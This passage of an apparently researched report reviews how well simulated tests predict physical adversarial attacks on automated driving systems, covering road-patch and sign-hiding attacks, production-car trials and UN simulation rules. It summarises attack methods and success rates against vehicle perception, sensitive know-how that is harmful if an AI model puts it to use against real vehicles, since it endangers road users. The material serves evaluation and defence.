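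- In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car moves, but its driving system receives simulated sensor data for the car's current position.
- In mixed reality, the real car moves and the system receives real sensor data with simulated objects inserted.
- In the physical test, the car, the track and the sensor data are all real.

The team compared DAVE-2, an end-to-end network they had trained on real camera images, with a modular system that finds obstacles in the depth data and plans a path around them. Both systems completed every run when the obstacles stood on straight sections. The table gives the failed runs in two other scenarios. A run failed if the car left the track or hit an obstacle.

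| System and scenario | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacle in a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacle in a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the bend, the end-to-end network failed every simulated run and no physical one. In the unfamiliar room, it failed every physical run and no simulated one. Either mismatch would spoil a simulated measurement of attack gain. In the bend, as with CARLA's images in the Cam2Sim test, a patch could not raise the simulated failure rate any further. In the unfamiliar room, a patch could show a large gain in simulation even though the real car fails without one.

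There were few runs, but chance would produce the end-to-end result in the bend only about 0.4% of the time. The modular system failed four times in the physical test and never in simulation, a difference chance would produce about 4% of the time. It failed twice in the vehicle-in-the-loop test, which is too few to distinguish that method from either simulation or the physical test.

To find out why the modular system failed, the team gave its planner the obstacles' true positions. All eight simulated runs and all eight physical runs then succeeded. The physical failures therefore came from perception, and the simulated depth data were too clean to reproduce them.

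### Errors in the images and in the motion

The team also compared camera images using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. With obstacles in view, simulated images scored 0.21 against real ones, while mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The high mixed-reality score is unsurprising because most of each image comes from the real camera.

The inserted objects were less accurate. The overlap between the outlines of a simulated obstacle and the real one was 0.81 at 40 centimetres and 0.68 at 160 centimetres. With two obstacles side by side, the overlap fell from 0.75 to 0.29.

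This limits the use of mixed reality for adversarial tests. The background is real, but the patch is still computer-generated, and the attack depends on the patch's colours and position. The green-screen test by Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues, which overestimated the attack, was mixed reality in this sense.

The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Its average turning radius was 0.98 metres in both directions, whereas the real car's was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 to the right. After one metre of a left turn at these radii, the simulated car would be 47 centimetres off a straight line and the real car 27. With the same throttle for three seconds, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one.

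Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of these errors because it uses the real car. The end-to-end network still failed all five runs in the bend, so correcting the motion without correcting the images did not help it. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size cars and better simulators, but they expect the severity to differ because their simulator was not photorealistic.

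### What 235 studies measured

Researchers rarely connect such errors with the outcome of a test, according to the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues. The team searched for peer-reviewed work published since 2018 and selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications. Of the 235 studies, 76% proposed ways to reduce the gap, and 94% reported some measurement or validation.

Only 61 studies, or 26%, used measures from more than one of four categories: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A method may make simulated images look more like photographs without making the simulated car fail where a real car does. Even a study that measures both may not show that the change in the images caused the change in the failures.

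The survey also distinguishes the data used to build a simulation from the evidence used to check it. A scene reconstructed from real recordings still needs to be checked against real behaviour. The survey's search terms did not target adversarial examples, so these percentages may differ for tests of adversarial patches.

### Attacks tried in CARLA and in the physical world

Many attacks have no matching figures from simulation and physical tests. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* presents AdvAD, a patch method tested on photographs, in CARLA and with printed patches. On COCO photographs, AdvAD lowered the average precision of three detectors to 28.3, compared with 54.2 for a plain grey patch, so the optimised pattern accounts for about 26 points of the drop.

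The team shows example images from the CARLA and printed tests but gives no error rates. These show that the patches can work there, but not how often. The team also calls its smoothing term important for physical robustness, although it measured the effect of removing that term only on photographs.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a camouflage pattern from CARLA physically by printing it on matte film and putting it on a 1:18 model car. The attack succeeded in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the group of networks. This was lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to differences between CARLA's scenes and the physical test locations. The film's colours or the camera could also have contributed. Rebuilding the test locations in the simulator would help separate these causes.

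In *Beyond Crash*, a vehicle driving ahead of the victim displays a patch that changes to suit the attacker's route. In CARLA, this attack brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. *Beyond Crash* also reports successful hijackings of a Donkey Car. These show that the attack can work outside a simulator, but tests on a small car cannot confirm the success rate for a full-size one.

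*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform based on CARLA that could supply more comparisons between simulated and physical results. It includes 23 attacks on sensor data and ten on the appearance of objects. It can pass control commands from the simulation to physical vehicles, including two small laboratory robots and production cars such as the Tesla Model 3.

The three-page description contains no measured attack results and no method for checking the printed pattern. If a real Tesla carries out commands that a network computed from rendered images, the vehicle's motion is real but the patch is still simulated.

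### A road patch, from recorded drives to a real car

*Dirty Road Can Attack* has one of the few direct comparisons between simulated and physical results. The team attacked OpenPilot's lane centring, which relies on detected lane lines, with patches that look like dirty asphalt. They optimised each patch on a recorded drive. Whenever the patch pulled the car sideways, a simple motion model computed the new position, and a program shifted and rotated the next recorded frame to match.

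With this extra step, the attack succeeded in 66% of the driving scenarios using a 12-metre patch. It never succeeded when the team instead optimised for random views around a single frame. The success rate was higher with longer patches, reaching 100% at 36 metres.

The team then checked different parts of the attack separately:

| Test | Patch length | What the test left simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
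| Recorded drives | 36 m | patch and car's motion | 100% success |
| Printed road at 1:12 scale | equivalent to 12 m | car's motion, not tested | steering 24.5° left |
| LGSVL simulator | 70 m | road, patch and car | 100% success |
| Toyota Camry | no patch | error in lane detection | 10 collisions in 10 runs |

The printed test used the same pattern and network as its digital counterpart. The steering angle differed by only 1.1 degrees from the expected 23.4 degrees to the left. Without the patch, the system steered 0.9 degrees to the right. The close match is good evidence that printing and the camera barely weakened this pattern, but the test covered only one patch, with the camera on a tripod.

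The steering angle also stayed between 20 and 24 degrees in 12 kinds of light, up to 1,210 lux. Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on the sunny afternoons when they tested production cars. The printed patch's behaviour in strong sunlight is therefore unknown.

For the Camry test, the team fed lane-detection errors from the simulator into OpenPilot and drove at 28 mph past cardboard boxes beside the lane. The car hit the boxes in every run with the attack and in none of the ten runs without it. The lane departure warning didn't sound, because it relied on the same faulty lane detection. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

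The Camry's automatic emergency brake never activated. The team thinks it reacts only when a collision is almost certain. Cardboard also reflects radar weakly, so a real truck might have triggered the brake.

The miniature test shows that a printed patch can produce a wrong steering command, and the Camry test shows that a simulated error can make a real car crash, but nobody drove a real car over a printed patch. The 70-metre patch in the simulator was also nearly six times as long as the one the miniature print represented. No physical result therefore corresponds directly to the simulator's 100% success rate.

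### Sign patches on four production cars

Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on cars that people can buy. They used four models from a list of five that includes a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry, but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four. Two of the cars recognised stop signs, and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs.

The team rebuilt three sign-hiding methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, and optimised each against two public detectors. With five pairs of car and sign, this gave 30 combinations. They tested each combination three times at 5 mph on a rooftop car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The table gives the number of successful combinations.

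| Attack | Reported success on other research detectors | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. A combination that failed three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, but 84 failed runs across 28 combinations are strong evidence that these patches rarely work on these cars under these conditions.

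The 51.6% and 6.67% come from different networks. The papers tested transfer to other research detectors, while the cars use detectors that are unknown. Some of the difference also appeared before any car was involved. When Wang and colleagues printed the patches and tested them on six research detectors, the average success rate was 39.1%. FTE reached 35.7%, far below its reported 89.8%.

FTE's original developers had reported success against one production car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also claimed consistent success against a commercial sign-recognition system. The newer results show why testing one car is not enough. Two stop-sign patches fooled car 2, but even that car recognised every altered speed-limit sign.

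The low speed probably made the attacks look weaker, because it gave the car much more time to recognise the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. There seems to have been no later test on several production cars. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) instead uses small physical vehicles to study how attacks affect the whole driving system.

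### How memory changes a sign attack

To test the cars' memory, Wang and colleagues put a clean sign in each car's view for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the sign's position. Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory in every run, while car 1 never did. An object tracker usually keeps a lost object for at most three seconds.

The team then estimated how often a hiding attack would defeat such a memory. They divided the approach into $n$ stretches and measured the share of frames $f_i$ in which the detector missed the sign in stretch $i$. Their estimate is

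$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the approach, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the shortest time in which it can memorise a sign. The exponent is the number of chances to memorise the sign in each stretch. The attack has to succeed at every chance, so one weak stretch can ruin it.

Even when the attacker had full access to the detector, memory reduced the estimated success rate from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2, from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB, and from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE. On the six other research detectors, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

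The team suggests that memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed on production cars. But all six stop-sign combinations also failed on Car 1, which had no such memory, and the only car that any patch fooled was Car 2, which did. Differences between the cars' detectors must therefore matter too.

The formula also uses a detector's share of missed frames as its chance of failing to memorise the sign and multiplies these chances as if they were independent. As with trackers, clusters of missed frames could change the result.

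The formula is also a poor fit for automated cars because it counts an attack as failed even if the sign is recognised only just before the stop line. That is soon enough for a dashboard display but too late for braking, since a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. With RP2's measured miss rates and a memorisation time of half a second, the formula gives a success rate of 2% over the whole 30-metre approach, but 73% if only the stretches beyond 15 metres count. Part of that 73% is not due to the patch, because the detector also misses clean signs at long range.

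A car's memory of the signs it has detected helps an attacker create a false sign but makes it harder to hide a real one. If the car has five independent chances to detect a sign and the attack works half the time at each, the car will memorise a false sign in 97% of approaches, while a hiding attack will succeed in only 3%. On the six research detectors, the team estimated a success rate of 64.2% for SIB's false signs and 12.4% for its hidden ones, a difference that open-loop scores would not reveal.

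### What regulators require of a simulated test

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted global rules for fully automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A forum official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, as reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The same requirements appear under two international agreements because countries such as the United States and China belong to only one of them.

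According to *ADS* (2026), from the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers must combine virtual, track and road tests. They must also present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system can drive safely. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, also requires a credibility assessment for simulation tools.

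A credibility assessment evaluates whether the simulator is accurate enough for its purpose, but does not by itself determine which hazards the manufacturer has to simulate. The summary of GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists normal driving, critical situations and system failures. It does not mention adversarial inputs, so it is unclear whether the rules require tests with them.

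A simulator could pass an assessment based on ordinary driving but give wrong results for adversarial patches. It might accurately reproduce braking distances and the detection of normal signs but render a printed pattern's colours incorrectly. For the assessment to cover patches, the manufacturer would have to test the same patterns on the same network, both in the simulator and in print, and compare the results.

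The UN rules do not apply to driver-assistance systems, so they do not cover OpenPilot's lane centring or the sign displays in the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested.
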